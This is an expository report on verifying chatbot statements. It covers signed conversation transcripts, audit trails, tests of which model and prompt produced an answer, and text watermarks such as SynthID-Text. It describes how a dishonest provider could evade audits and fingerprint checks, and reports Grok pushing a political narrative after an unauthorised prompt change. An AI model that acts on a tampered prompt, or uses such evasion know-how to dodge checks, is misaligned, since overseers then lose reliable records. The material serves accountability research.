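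A *Merkle tree* combines many hashes into one. For an account with 1,024 conversations, the software hashes each conversation, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing, a single hash remains, called the *root*. Changing any conversation changes the root. To show that one conversation belongs to the tree, the server supplies the hash next to it in the first round, the hash next to the resulting pair in the second, and so on, for ten hashes in all. The verifier hashes the conversation, combines the result with each supplied hash in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, whereas the hashes of the other 1,023 conversations would take up about 32 kilobytes, and the verifier never sees the text of any other conversation.

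A *digital signature* connects a hash to a person or organisation. The signer produces signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A signature on one text fails the check on any other. Signing a root therefore commits the signer to everything beneath it.

Engineers have combined these tools for decades. Xing and colleagues trace tamper-evident logs, in which any later change is detectable, to 1990s work on computers that an intruder might take over. Those logs are designed as a single list that only grows. Chatbot conversations don't fit that pattern, because users regenerate answers, edit old questions and delete whole sessions. Certificate Transparency, a public log of website security certificates, lets outsiders compare signed roots and detect a server that shows different people different histories. This method depends on the certificates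 being public, so it doesn't suit private conversations.

### Branches, conversations and accounts

Each VCT entry contains one question and its answer. It also includes the hash of the previous entry, a model name and settings, details of any uploaded files, and the time.

In the lowest layer, entries form hash chains. When a user regenerates an answer or edits an earlier question, the chain splits at that point and the old version stays as a separate branch. In the middle layer, a Merkle tree combines the last hash of every branch in a conversation. The top layer combines the roots of all conversations into one account root. Altering a single word in an old answer would therefore change the account root.

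The user and the provider both sign that root. After each exchange, the server calculates the new root, signs it, and sends it to the user's device with the hashes needed to check the change. The device starts from the last root it accepted, confirms that the new exchange leads to the new root, and adds its own signature. It needs to store only the latest root, the signatures and a few keys, not the conversations. Because the server signs first, the user already holds the provider's commitment to an answer before signing. The user's signature mainly protects the provider, since the user cannot later claim to have asked something different, but it also stops the provider from inventing questions.

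When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a new hash computed from the old root, the time and a deletion label. The server can then remove the text, but the account still contains evidence that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it. Anyone who had kept a full copy could still show that it matched the record. A device must have the account's latest state before it can delete a conversation, and other devices must accept the deletion before they add anything further. Without these rules, a phone might add a message to a conversation that a laptop had just deleted.

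To share part of a conversation, the user selects some exchanges and the server proves that they belong to the signed account. The server then copies them into a new chain, and the user and the server both sign its last hash. A recipient can check the excerpt with the two public keys, without contacting the server or seeing the rest of the account. The excerpt remains valid if the user later deletes the original.

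### A server that shows devices different histories

A dishonest provider might show a user's phone and laptop different versions of the account, each with valid signatures. The devices detect this by exchanging their latest signed roots over an encrypted channel. If both have finished synchronising and the roots still differ, the server has given them inconsistent histories.

A second check detects a server that withholds messages and adds them later. Suppose the laptop requests an update at noon and the server sends a state that the user last signed at 11:00. If the server later supplies a phone message dated 11:30, the laptop rejects it, because the server should have included that message at noon.

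The test for outside auditors is weaker than the one the devices run. Under the published procedure, an auditor declares a fork, meaning two incompatible histories, whenever two validly signed roots differ. But an honest account also has a different root after every message, so a user could submit yesterday's root and today's, and the auditor would wrongly declare a fork. The auditor also needs evidence that both devices had synchronised, which the two signatures do not supply. This gap in the method of proof can probably be fixed, but Xing and colleagues list users who frame the provider among the threats VCT should withstand.

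### What the prototype costs

Xing and colleagues built a prototype of VCT in Python and tested it on one computer with synthetic conversations, repeating each measurement 50 times. In an almost empty account, creating, extending or deleting a conversation took about 0.3 milliseconds. With 100 conversations, it took around 7 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 18.5 milliseconds. A user would not notice these delays beside the time a chatbot takes to write an answer.

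The storage figure depends more on the test conditions. In a 20-conversation account where each exchange contained about 21 kilobytes of text and file details, the hashes and signatures added 0.9% to storage. With 41 bytes of placeholder text per exchange, they took up almost three times as much space as the text. The security data was 20,896 bytes in both tests, or roughly 200 bytes per exchange. Many chatbot exchanges are much shorter than 21 kilobytes, which is more than 3,000 words. An exchange of 2 kilobytes, a few hundred words, would have an overhead of about 10%, which is still small.

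The prototype passed all of its security tests, which included forged signatures, altered excerpts and conflicting account histories. The timings exclude network delays, disk storage and heavy traffic. The storage test did not cover accounts used for years, which Xing and colleagues expect may need a way to archive old signatures. They also leave lost, stolen and replaced keys outside the design, which is a practical problem because VCT derives the user's signing key partly from the login password, so changing the password would produce a different key.

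### Recording how a company changed its chatbot

A signed transcript contains almost nothing about how the company built or tested its chatbot, and Walters lacked that evidence against OpenAI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a different record for this purpose, a hash-chained log of events that covers training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), evaluation, deployment, changes to settings, monitoring and incidents. The log also includes human decisions, with who approved a release or waived a requirement and the reason they gave.

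In one of their scenarios, an invented bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later tell him the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was live that day, what prompt templates it used, which customers had access, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Ojewale and colleagues say this information is often scattered across a company's configuration files, development tools and email. With an audit trail, an investigator could search for every event with the chatbot's identifier around the date of the complaint.

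| Question about the mortgage advice | VCT transcript | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot tell the customer? | Full question and answer | Usually a hash or summary, with a pointer to fuller logs |
| Which version was running? | The model name that the server entered | Deployment events with version identifiers |
| Who approved it? | No record | Named approvals and waivers |
| Who can detect a later change? | Anyone holding the earlier signed root | Anyone holding an earlier hash from outside the company |

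Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that can store a hash of each request and response instead of the full text. A customer with an exact copy of the response could check it against the hash, and the surrounding log entries would show which version the bank was running.

The audit trail is easier to falsify if the company alone keeps it. The library's basic log has a hash chain but no required signature, so a company with the only copy could rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it. It could also cut entries off the end, and the remaining chain would still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger versions that would address this, with signatures, outside timestamps or a neutral organisation that holds the log. No version can detect an approval that was false when it was entered. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the log shows the order of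 events but not their causes. If complaints began a day after a prompt change, investigators would still have to establish whether the change caused them.

### What a signed transcript proves

*Non-repudiation* means that someone who has signed a record cannot credibly deny it later. This helps in a dispute over a false chatbot answer, because the provider cannot credibly claim that the user invented the answer or that the chatbot gave it to someone else. But the user's signature shows only that a device with the user's key accepted the record, not that the user believed the answer or even read it.

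Xing and colleagues state that VCT does not check factual correctness, so a false statement gets the same two signatures as an accurate one. VCT does not help anyone notice the error, but it makes the record of the statement more reliable, and that record is the first step towards a penalty. It may also prevent disputes in court over whether the record is authentic.

The transcript does not prove which model wrote the answer either. The server fills in the model name, so a provider that substituted a cheaper model could enter the name of the expensive one. The listed fields do not include the system prompt, so the record might omit an instruction that caused the falsehood.

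*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a simpler design with similar limits. Each response from a model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, carries a signature that ties it to the request. Guan states that the signature does not prove that the answer is true, that no hidden prompt exists, or that particular model weights produced the text. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that this signer signed the response.

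VCT also cannot show that nothing was said elsewhere. A user may have a second account or have used another company's chatbot. A user and a provider could also collude to sign a conversation that never took place, and Xing and colleagues exclude collusion from their analysis. Collusion matters most to a third party like Walters, who would have signed nothing and would have to rely on at least one of them being honest.

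### Genuine excerpts that mislead

A shared excerpt can be genuine and still give a false impression. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a game of answering every question wrongly. He then asks whether a named doctor has ever lost her licence, and it says yes. He shares only the second exchange. Both signatures are valid, so to readers it looks like a certified accusation against the doctor.

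Xing and colleagues say that recipients can detect omissions, but this applies only to exchanges missing from the set that both parties signed. The new chain contains no link to the rest of the conversation, so recipients cannot tell what the user left out. Regenerated answers create the same problem, because a user could ask for twenty versions, get one that is false, and share it as though it were the chatbot's normal answer.

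The excerpt could instead keep the links from the original chain. The doctor exchange would then contain the hash of an earlier entry, so a reader would know that something came before it. Revealing the nineteen other answers would also require including information about the conversation's other branches. Either change might disclose more than the user wants to share, even if only that other messages exist. VCT omits both the links and the branch information, which protects privacy but gives the reader less context.

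In a lawsuit, the other side can usually supply what an excerpt leaves out, as OpenAI did with the rest of the exchange about Walters. VCT would make the added text more convincing, because the provider could prove that the omitted turns belonged to the same signed account. But if the user deletes the conversation and the server removes the text, the misleading excerpt can still be verified, but its context is gone. A provider that signs excerpts therefore has a reason to keep the surrounding conversation even when the user wants it deleted.

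### Who would want such records

Providers gain some protection from forged transcripts, but they can no longer dispute what their systems wrote, and they give every dissatisfied customer a signed copy of the evidence. An ordinary internal log already provides much of that protection, as OpenAI's did. None of the four lawsuits depended on a forged record, so the benefit may look small to a company deciding whether to build a system for such records.

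Business customers have a stronger reason than individual users to ask for signed records. A bank or law firm that passes on a false answer may need to prove that the answer came from its supplier, and it can make signed records a condition of the contract. Individual users have little bargaining power, and few would want to look after a signing key in case of a dispute. A rule like the one in *Acting with AI*, which would count alterable logs as evidence of a design defect, would also give providers a reason to offer signed records.

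A user can sometimes get a verifiable record without the provider having to help or change anything. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes Web Proofs, in which an independent notary co-signs a record of the encrypted session between a user's software and a model's API. In the paper's tests, calls with a proof typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. Users can hide private parts of the record, but whoever runs the software can still choose which outputs to reveal. The method also has to be running before the conversation starts. The owner of an automated trading agent, the paper's demonstration case, can plan for disputes in advance, but Moffatt had no reason to arrange for a notary before asking an airline's website about a funeral fare.

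## Showing which model and instructions produced a statement

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa to people who tagged its X account, @grok. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported dozens of these replies, some to posts on unrelated subjects.

xAI blamed Grok's system prompt. In a post that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces in part, the company dated an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. IT-Online quotes more of the statement, according to which the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's internal policies. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process,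 monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. The replies were public, so anyone could confirm what Grok had written and roughly when the replies began, but everything about the cause came from xAI. The company did not name the person responsible or disclose how they had made the change. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was to blame. Grok's own output attributed the South Africa replies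 to an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to mention it even in answers to unrelated questions. Such an instruction would fit the replies, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that Grok is not a reliable source.

xAI did publish prompts. xAI's GitHub page lists a collection of them for the Grok assistant and the @grok account. The collection has a history of changes to the published text, but that doesn't prove which text the company's servers were using. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies on a prompt that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he suggested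 that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would prevent careless omissions, though readers would still be trusting xAI to run the automation honestly.

If xAI's account of the May incident is right, the same weights could have produced ordinary replies on 13 May and the strange ones on 14 May. Knowing which version of Grok produced the replies would not have explained the difference.

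### What a complete record would include

Several parts of a deployed system can make an answer false, so a full attribution would record the state of each part when the system produced the answer.

| Part of the system | How it can change an answer |
|---|---|
| Weights and their numerical precision | Training shapes what the model tends to say. *Quantisation*, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save money, changes its output slightly |
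| System prompt and earlier conversation | They can call for a particular answer, as in xAI's account of the Grok replies |
| Sampling settings | They control how often the model chooses a less likely word. A *random seed*, the number that starts the random choices, fixes which one |
| Retrieved documents | A web page can supply the falsehood, or the model can garble a page that was correct |
| Tools | A database or another program can return a wrong figure |
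| Software build and hardware | Bugs and rounding errors can change the choice of words |

The software build is easy to overlook. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the model's most likely tokens (words or pieces of words), so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. An investigator who checked only the weights and the prompt would have missed the bug.

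Most of this record would take up little space. Weights and software stay the same for days or weeks, so a provider could store one hash for each and refer to it in every answer. Retrieved web pages are harder to record because they change, so the provider would have to keep a copy of what the model read.

### Why the same question may get a different answer

An investigator who tests a disputed answer by repeating the question may get a different answer. In the Walters case, the same prompt produced a summary of a different lawsuit the next day. One reason answers vary is that a model scores every token that could come next and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the same input should give the same answer.

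Running the same model again with the same instructions often doesn't reproduce a statement, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition inside a language model depends partly on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and all the text after that token may then be different.

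Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on the same software produced 80 different outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with greedy decoding, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Engineers can remove much of this variation by using the same hardware and calculations that don't depend on the server's load, but few outside investigators will have the provider's exact set-up.

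Failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the system never gave it. Reproducing the answer is better evidence that the system did give it, but shows only that the system could have written those words.

### Whether a service runs the model it names

Investigators may want to know whether a service generally runs the model it advertises, or whether that model produced a particular statement. Most research has addressed the first question, because many customers buy access to models through intermediaries that could save money by substituting a cheaper model.

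Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same word or character. The auditor then calculates

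D = (average match between two reference answers) + (average match between two service answers) − 2 × (average match between a reference answer and a service answer).

Suppose the reference model writes "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", which match in two positions. The service writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran", which also match in two. The four pairs that combine one sentence from each source have only one match, "sat", so they average 0.25. D is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If the two sources had the same distribution, D would be close to zero on average.

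To test whether D is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, including quantisation. With about ten samples per prompt, the test detected changes at a median rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, they audited services from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose services all passed. The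 paper discloses this and states that no audited company received the results before publication.

These figures are now historical. The differences found at 11 services were not proof of fraud, because quantisation, a software error or a badly implemented setting could each have caused them. But only two of the providers had disclosed any optimisation that would change the output, so customers had little chance of knowing about the differences.

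### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues considered a provider that is trying to cheat. They trained software to distinguish the writing of original models from that of their quantised versions, but its accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model to name itself was no more useful, because a system prompt could tell one company's model to say it was another's.

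Gao's test also performed worse in their experiments. When a service used a quantised model for one answer in five and the genuine one for the rest, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags an honest service. On smaller models, it detected even full substitution less than 20% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found the test strong against the same kind of quantisation. An auditor should probably check the test on the model in question before relying on the 77.4% figure.

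A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word is a more sensitive check, but providers can withhold these probabilities. Several providers restricted a related feature after researchers showed that it exposed more of a model's internal scores than intended.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three "shadow" services, which resell unofficial access to well-known models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that were statistically different from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as honest, because the result covers only the samples tested.

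Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the audit much cheaper by asking simpler questions. Their five prompts each ask the model to choose from a short list of items, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so an auditor can identify them from how often they choose each item. With invented figures, suppose a reference model chooses the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 attempts, while the service chooses it in 20 of 50. If both had the same preferences, the best estimate of the share choosing 7 would be 720 out of 1,050, or about 69%, and the service should have chosen it about 34 times. For each count, the auditor calculates

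(observed − expected)² / expected

and adds up the results, which here come to 19.9. Two identical models would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The method then combines the results of the five prompts in a way that lets one very unusual result outweigh several ordinary ones.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, substituting each for every other. With 250 requests, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the reference answers. They set the nominal false alarm rate at 5%, so an honest service audited every week would probably fail two or three times a year. A single failed audit would therefore be a poor basis for a penalty.

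The same audit often failed services that were running the right model with different instructions. GPT-6 Sol failed every time the researchers added a persona or a long neutral passage to its prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time after changes as small as a request for direct or lowercase answers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a test based only on outputs cannot determine the cause of a difference. In a case like Grok's, regular audits might reveal that something had changed on a particular day, but the provider's records would still be needed to show what had changed.

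### Checking one answer against the weights

To check a specific answer, an investigator needs evidence from the moment the system produced it. An audit in June, for example, cannot establish which model produced a false statement in May.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers save a small fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. An answer of 500 tokens, a few hundred words, needs about 4 kilobytes. A verifier with the same weights can later run the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compare the activations with the saved fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the words together.

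Activations depend on everything the model has read, so an undisclosed system prompt also changes them. Ong and colleagues tested hidden instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement, to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, and to praise tacos. They set the limit for an acceptable match at 38 large discrepancies among the 128 values. Runs without hidden instructions never had more than 28, even on different hardware and software, while runs with them never had fewer than 67. The method made no errors in any of their tests.

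They expect smaller changes, such as minor prompt edits or slight further training, to be much harder to detect. This is a serious limitation for tracing false statements. Changing a single number in a shop chatbot's instructions can make it give customers the wrong refund period, but that edit might affect the activations less than an instruction to praise tacos.

Karvonen and colleagues point out another weakness in which a provider could write an answer with a cheap model, or by hand, then run the text through the expensive model to create a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint would show that the expensive model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

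Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words by using the random seed. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number.

Anyone with the seed can regenerate the random numbers. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. Adding these to the scores gives 2.1 and 2.4, so a system using the stated model, prompt and settings writes "no". If the provider's record has "yes", the verifier notes a gap of 0.3. Rounding errors occasionally cause small gaps, but frequent or large gaps suggest a different model, prompt or setting. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from systems run as stated matched the verifier's choice.

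Token-DiFR distinguished heavily quantised models from honestly run ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder quantisation usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a slightly raised temperature when the honestly generated answers came from mixed hardware. The provider does no extra computation but must keep and disclose the seed.

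A false statement may be only 20 or 30 tokens long, far too short for these error rates to apply. Karvonen and colleagues note that small faults leave more than 95% of tokens unchanged, and they regard an answer as effectively legitimate if it is identical to what the correct system would have produced. That view is also sensible in a dispute over accountability, because if the advertised model would have made the same false statement with the same seed, a secret substitution did not cause it. But the provider should have to record the seed before any dispute. Otherwise it could try seeds until one produced the short answer it wanted to defend.

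### Proofs and attested hardware

Both checks require the verifier to have the weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their commercial models. A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that those weights and that input lead to that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the provider can also keep the input secret. A company could prove that it had used a particular system prompt and disclose the text only to a court.

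These proofs take a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Another system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model about half that size. These results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be faster, but everyday use would require speeds several orders of magnitude higher.

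Hardware attestation is much closer to being practical. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter while a program runs. The processor hashes the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A user compares that hash with the expected one. If the isolated program also signs each answer, the user can trace the answer to the attested software.

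Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slowed a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. It reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request, though commercial services normally handle many at once. The first word of each answer also took 9% to 16% longer to appear.

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. It also requires some openness, because a hash of secret software shows only that the software hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues conclude that the software running the model would have to be open source, and that users would need a reliable way to match hashes to models. A certifier could record that hash when it tested a system, which would help confirm that the deployed system is the one that passed.

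The methods ask for quite different disclosures:

| Method | What it can establish | What the provider must disclose | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | Whether the service's answers generally resemble the claimed model's | Nothing, if the auditor has trusted reference answers | Under $0.05 (Miao and colleagues) to just under $1 (Gao and colleagues) |
| TOPLOC | Whether the claimed model and prompt processed this text | Fingerprints and prompt to the verifier, who also needs the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
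| Token-DiFR | Whether the claimed system would have chosen these words | Seed, settings and prompt to the verifier, who also needs the weights | No extra computation for the provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed weights and input led to this output | A commitment to the weights | 803 seconds or more per token |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights the machine had loaded | Open software and a hash of the weights | About 3% of capacity under load |

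### The hidden prompt in a dispute

In lawsuits over false statements, the system prompt will probably matter more often than the model's weights. When a business runs another company's model, each company has a reason to blame the other, and the wording of the prompt may determine which is responsible under the division that Evans and colleagues propose.

A deployer can send a system prompt to an attested program like any other input, so attesting the model would not show which prompt it received. The signed record of each answer would also have to include a hash of the prompt. The signed transcripts that Xing and colleagues propose could include this hash. With this record, users of Grok could have confirmed that its prompt changed on 14 May, even if xAI did not publish the text. A court or regulator could later order xAI to hand over the prompt, then check it against the hash.

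Companies have legitimate reasons to keep prompts private. A prompt can contain business information, and publishing one that lists forbidden subjects may help people get around the restrictions. A hash protects these interests while preventing a company from passing off a more innocent prompt as the original after a complaint. It would not show who edited Grok's prompt or who told them to. That would take access records and testimony from inside xAI.

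All the checks on individual answers also require the investigator to know which service to ask. When someone copies a false paragraph into an email or onto a website, the copy usually lacks the seed, the fingerprint and the signature, and only a mark within the text itself could remain.

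## Watermarks in AI-generated text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a detector with the secret key can find it, even in a copied paragraph. This section's main example is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built and Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. An older method, the green list, uses simpler arithmetic.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to make a model favour a secret set of tokens that changes at every step. Before the model picks a token, the software hashes the preceding text together with a key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often.

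A detector with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Someone who has never seen the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance, so the detector calculates how far the count exceeds that number:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would contain 100 green tokens, give or take about 7. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 passages.

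This is strong evidence about a single disputed paragraph. But if a platform checked ten million human-written texts against the same threshold, it would wrongly flag about 110 of them according to the formula, which is an approximation, or about 133 according to an exact calculation. Both figures assume that each token's colour is independent of the others, which is not quite right, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. A provider should therefore also measure false alarms on real human writing.

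A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the text more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z-score above 5 in as few as 35 tokens by using a moderate bonus and comparing several possible continuations before choosing one.

### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replaced the bonus with a knockout tournament. For each new token, the software does the following:

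1. It hashes the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a random seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. Three rounds need eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
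5. It repeats this with the next round's scores until one candidate remains, which becomes the next token.

Suppose a model has written "The results were" and draws "clear" four times, "mixed" three times and "striking" once. The seed gives these scores:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| mixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| striking | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each of the four "clear" entries is paired by chance with a different word in the first round, all four are eliminated. In the second round, "striking" beats one "mixed", while the other two "mixed" entries are paired with each other. "Mixed" then beats "striking" in the final, and the model writes "The results were mixed". The winner's scores were 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67.

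To check a text, a detector recalculates the scores of every token and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before.

With two candidates in each match, the tournament doesn't change how often the model uses a word overall. The seed makes "mixed" more likely after some phrases and "clear" more likely after others, and these effects cancel out on average. If the same four tokens recur within an answer, the software skips the mark, because repeating the same bias could make the text repeat itself. Matches with more than two candidates produce a stronger mark but somewhat lower the quality of the text.

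The tournament has an effect only when the model has a choice of next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of SynthID-Text, gives the title of Newton's *Principia* as an example. After "Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so every candidate would be the same and the winner would carry no evidence of the watermark. Factual passages therefore contain less of the mark than other writing. This makes false statements harder to trace, since people often dispute names, dates and sums of money. An invented name may leave the model more choice than a real one, but most of the evidence would still have to come from the surrounding text.

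### The live test in Gemini

Before Google adopted the watermark, Dathathri and colleagues tested it on ordinary Gemini users. They sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

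In a smaller experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference for either on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. On one of Google's small open models, watermarking increased the time per token by 0.57%.

The live test is good evidence that the mark doesn't annoy users, a concern that had been a serious obstacle to adoption. It did not measure whether a detector could find the mark after users had copied and edited the answers. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on small open models, and found SynthID-Text easier to detect than the best competing watermarks in passages of the same length.

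### Marks that carry an account or session number

A green-list mark shows only that text probably came from a system using a particular key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classes it as "zero-bit" because it carries no message beyond its presence. A "multi-bit" mark would also contain a number, which could identify a model version, a customer account or a session. An investigator would find a session number far more useful than a company name, because it would lead to the system prompt and the rest of the conversation.

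Encoding an account identifier in a watermark requires more text. Distinguishing about a million accounts takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A simple design would divide the text into 20 parts and encode one bit in each, favouring words from one list for a 0 and from the opposite list for a 1. If 65% of tokens come from the favoured list, as in the earlier example, a text of 500 tokens gives each bit 25 tokens, and a majority count reads each bit correctly about 94% of the time. The chance of reading all 20 bits correctly is about 29%. With 2,000 tokens, it rises to about 98%.

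An error in a single bit could identify the wrong customer unless the code includes extra bits for error checking, and identifying the wrong customer is arguably worse than identifying no one.

In a more efficient design, a provider could give each account its own key and test a disputed text against all of them. But each additional key raises the chance of a false match. At the threshold of 4.2, an ordinary human paragraph would match about 11 of a million keys. Keeping the risk for the whole search at 1 in 90,000 would require a threshold of about 6.7, which would increase the length of text needed from 200 tokens to roughly 500.

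These calculations also assume that every token offers a choice. *A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) describes a watermark that skips tokens the model is nearly certain about, such as key terms and fixed expressions, and places the next bit in a later, less predictable token. This protects the wording, but a text full of fixed terms may not have enough other tokens to hold the whole number.

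A provider with good logs may not need a multi-bit mark. An investigator can identify the company from the simple mark, and the company can search its stored outputs for the passage. Dathathri and colleagues mention this kind of search as an alternative to watermarking, and note that it raises privacy concerns because the provider has to store everyone's conversations. A mark with an account number also poses a privacy risk, since anyone able to read it could identify an anonymous writer who had used a chatbot to polish a complaint.

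The watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI now use do not identify customers. Anthropic states that nothing in its mark or key reveals a user, an organisation or a chat. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports the same limit for OpenAI's mark. Both marks are for text that has left the service, unlike agent identifiers, which would label a running agent.

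### Current use and access to detectors

As far as Dathathri and colleagues knew, Google's use of SynthID-Text in Gemini was the first large deployment of a watermark of this kind. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released the software as open source. Other companies followed when a European Union duty to make AI-generated text detectable took effect on 2 August 2026.

Anthropic applies its text mark worldwide. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers all the company's current models and many older ones, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or related settings.

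OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain in October 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, it is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU. Elsewhere, business customers can switch it on for some models. A Canadian company that built a customer-service chatbot on one of OpenAI's models could therefore leave the chatbot's answers unmarked.

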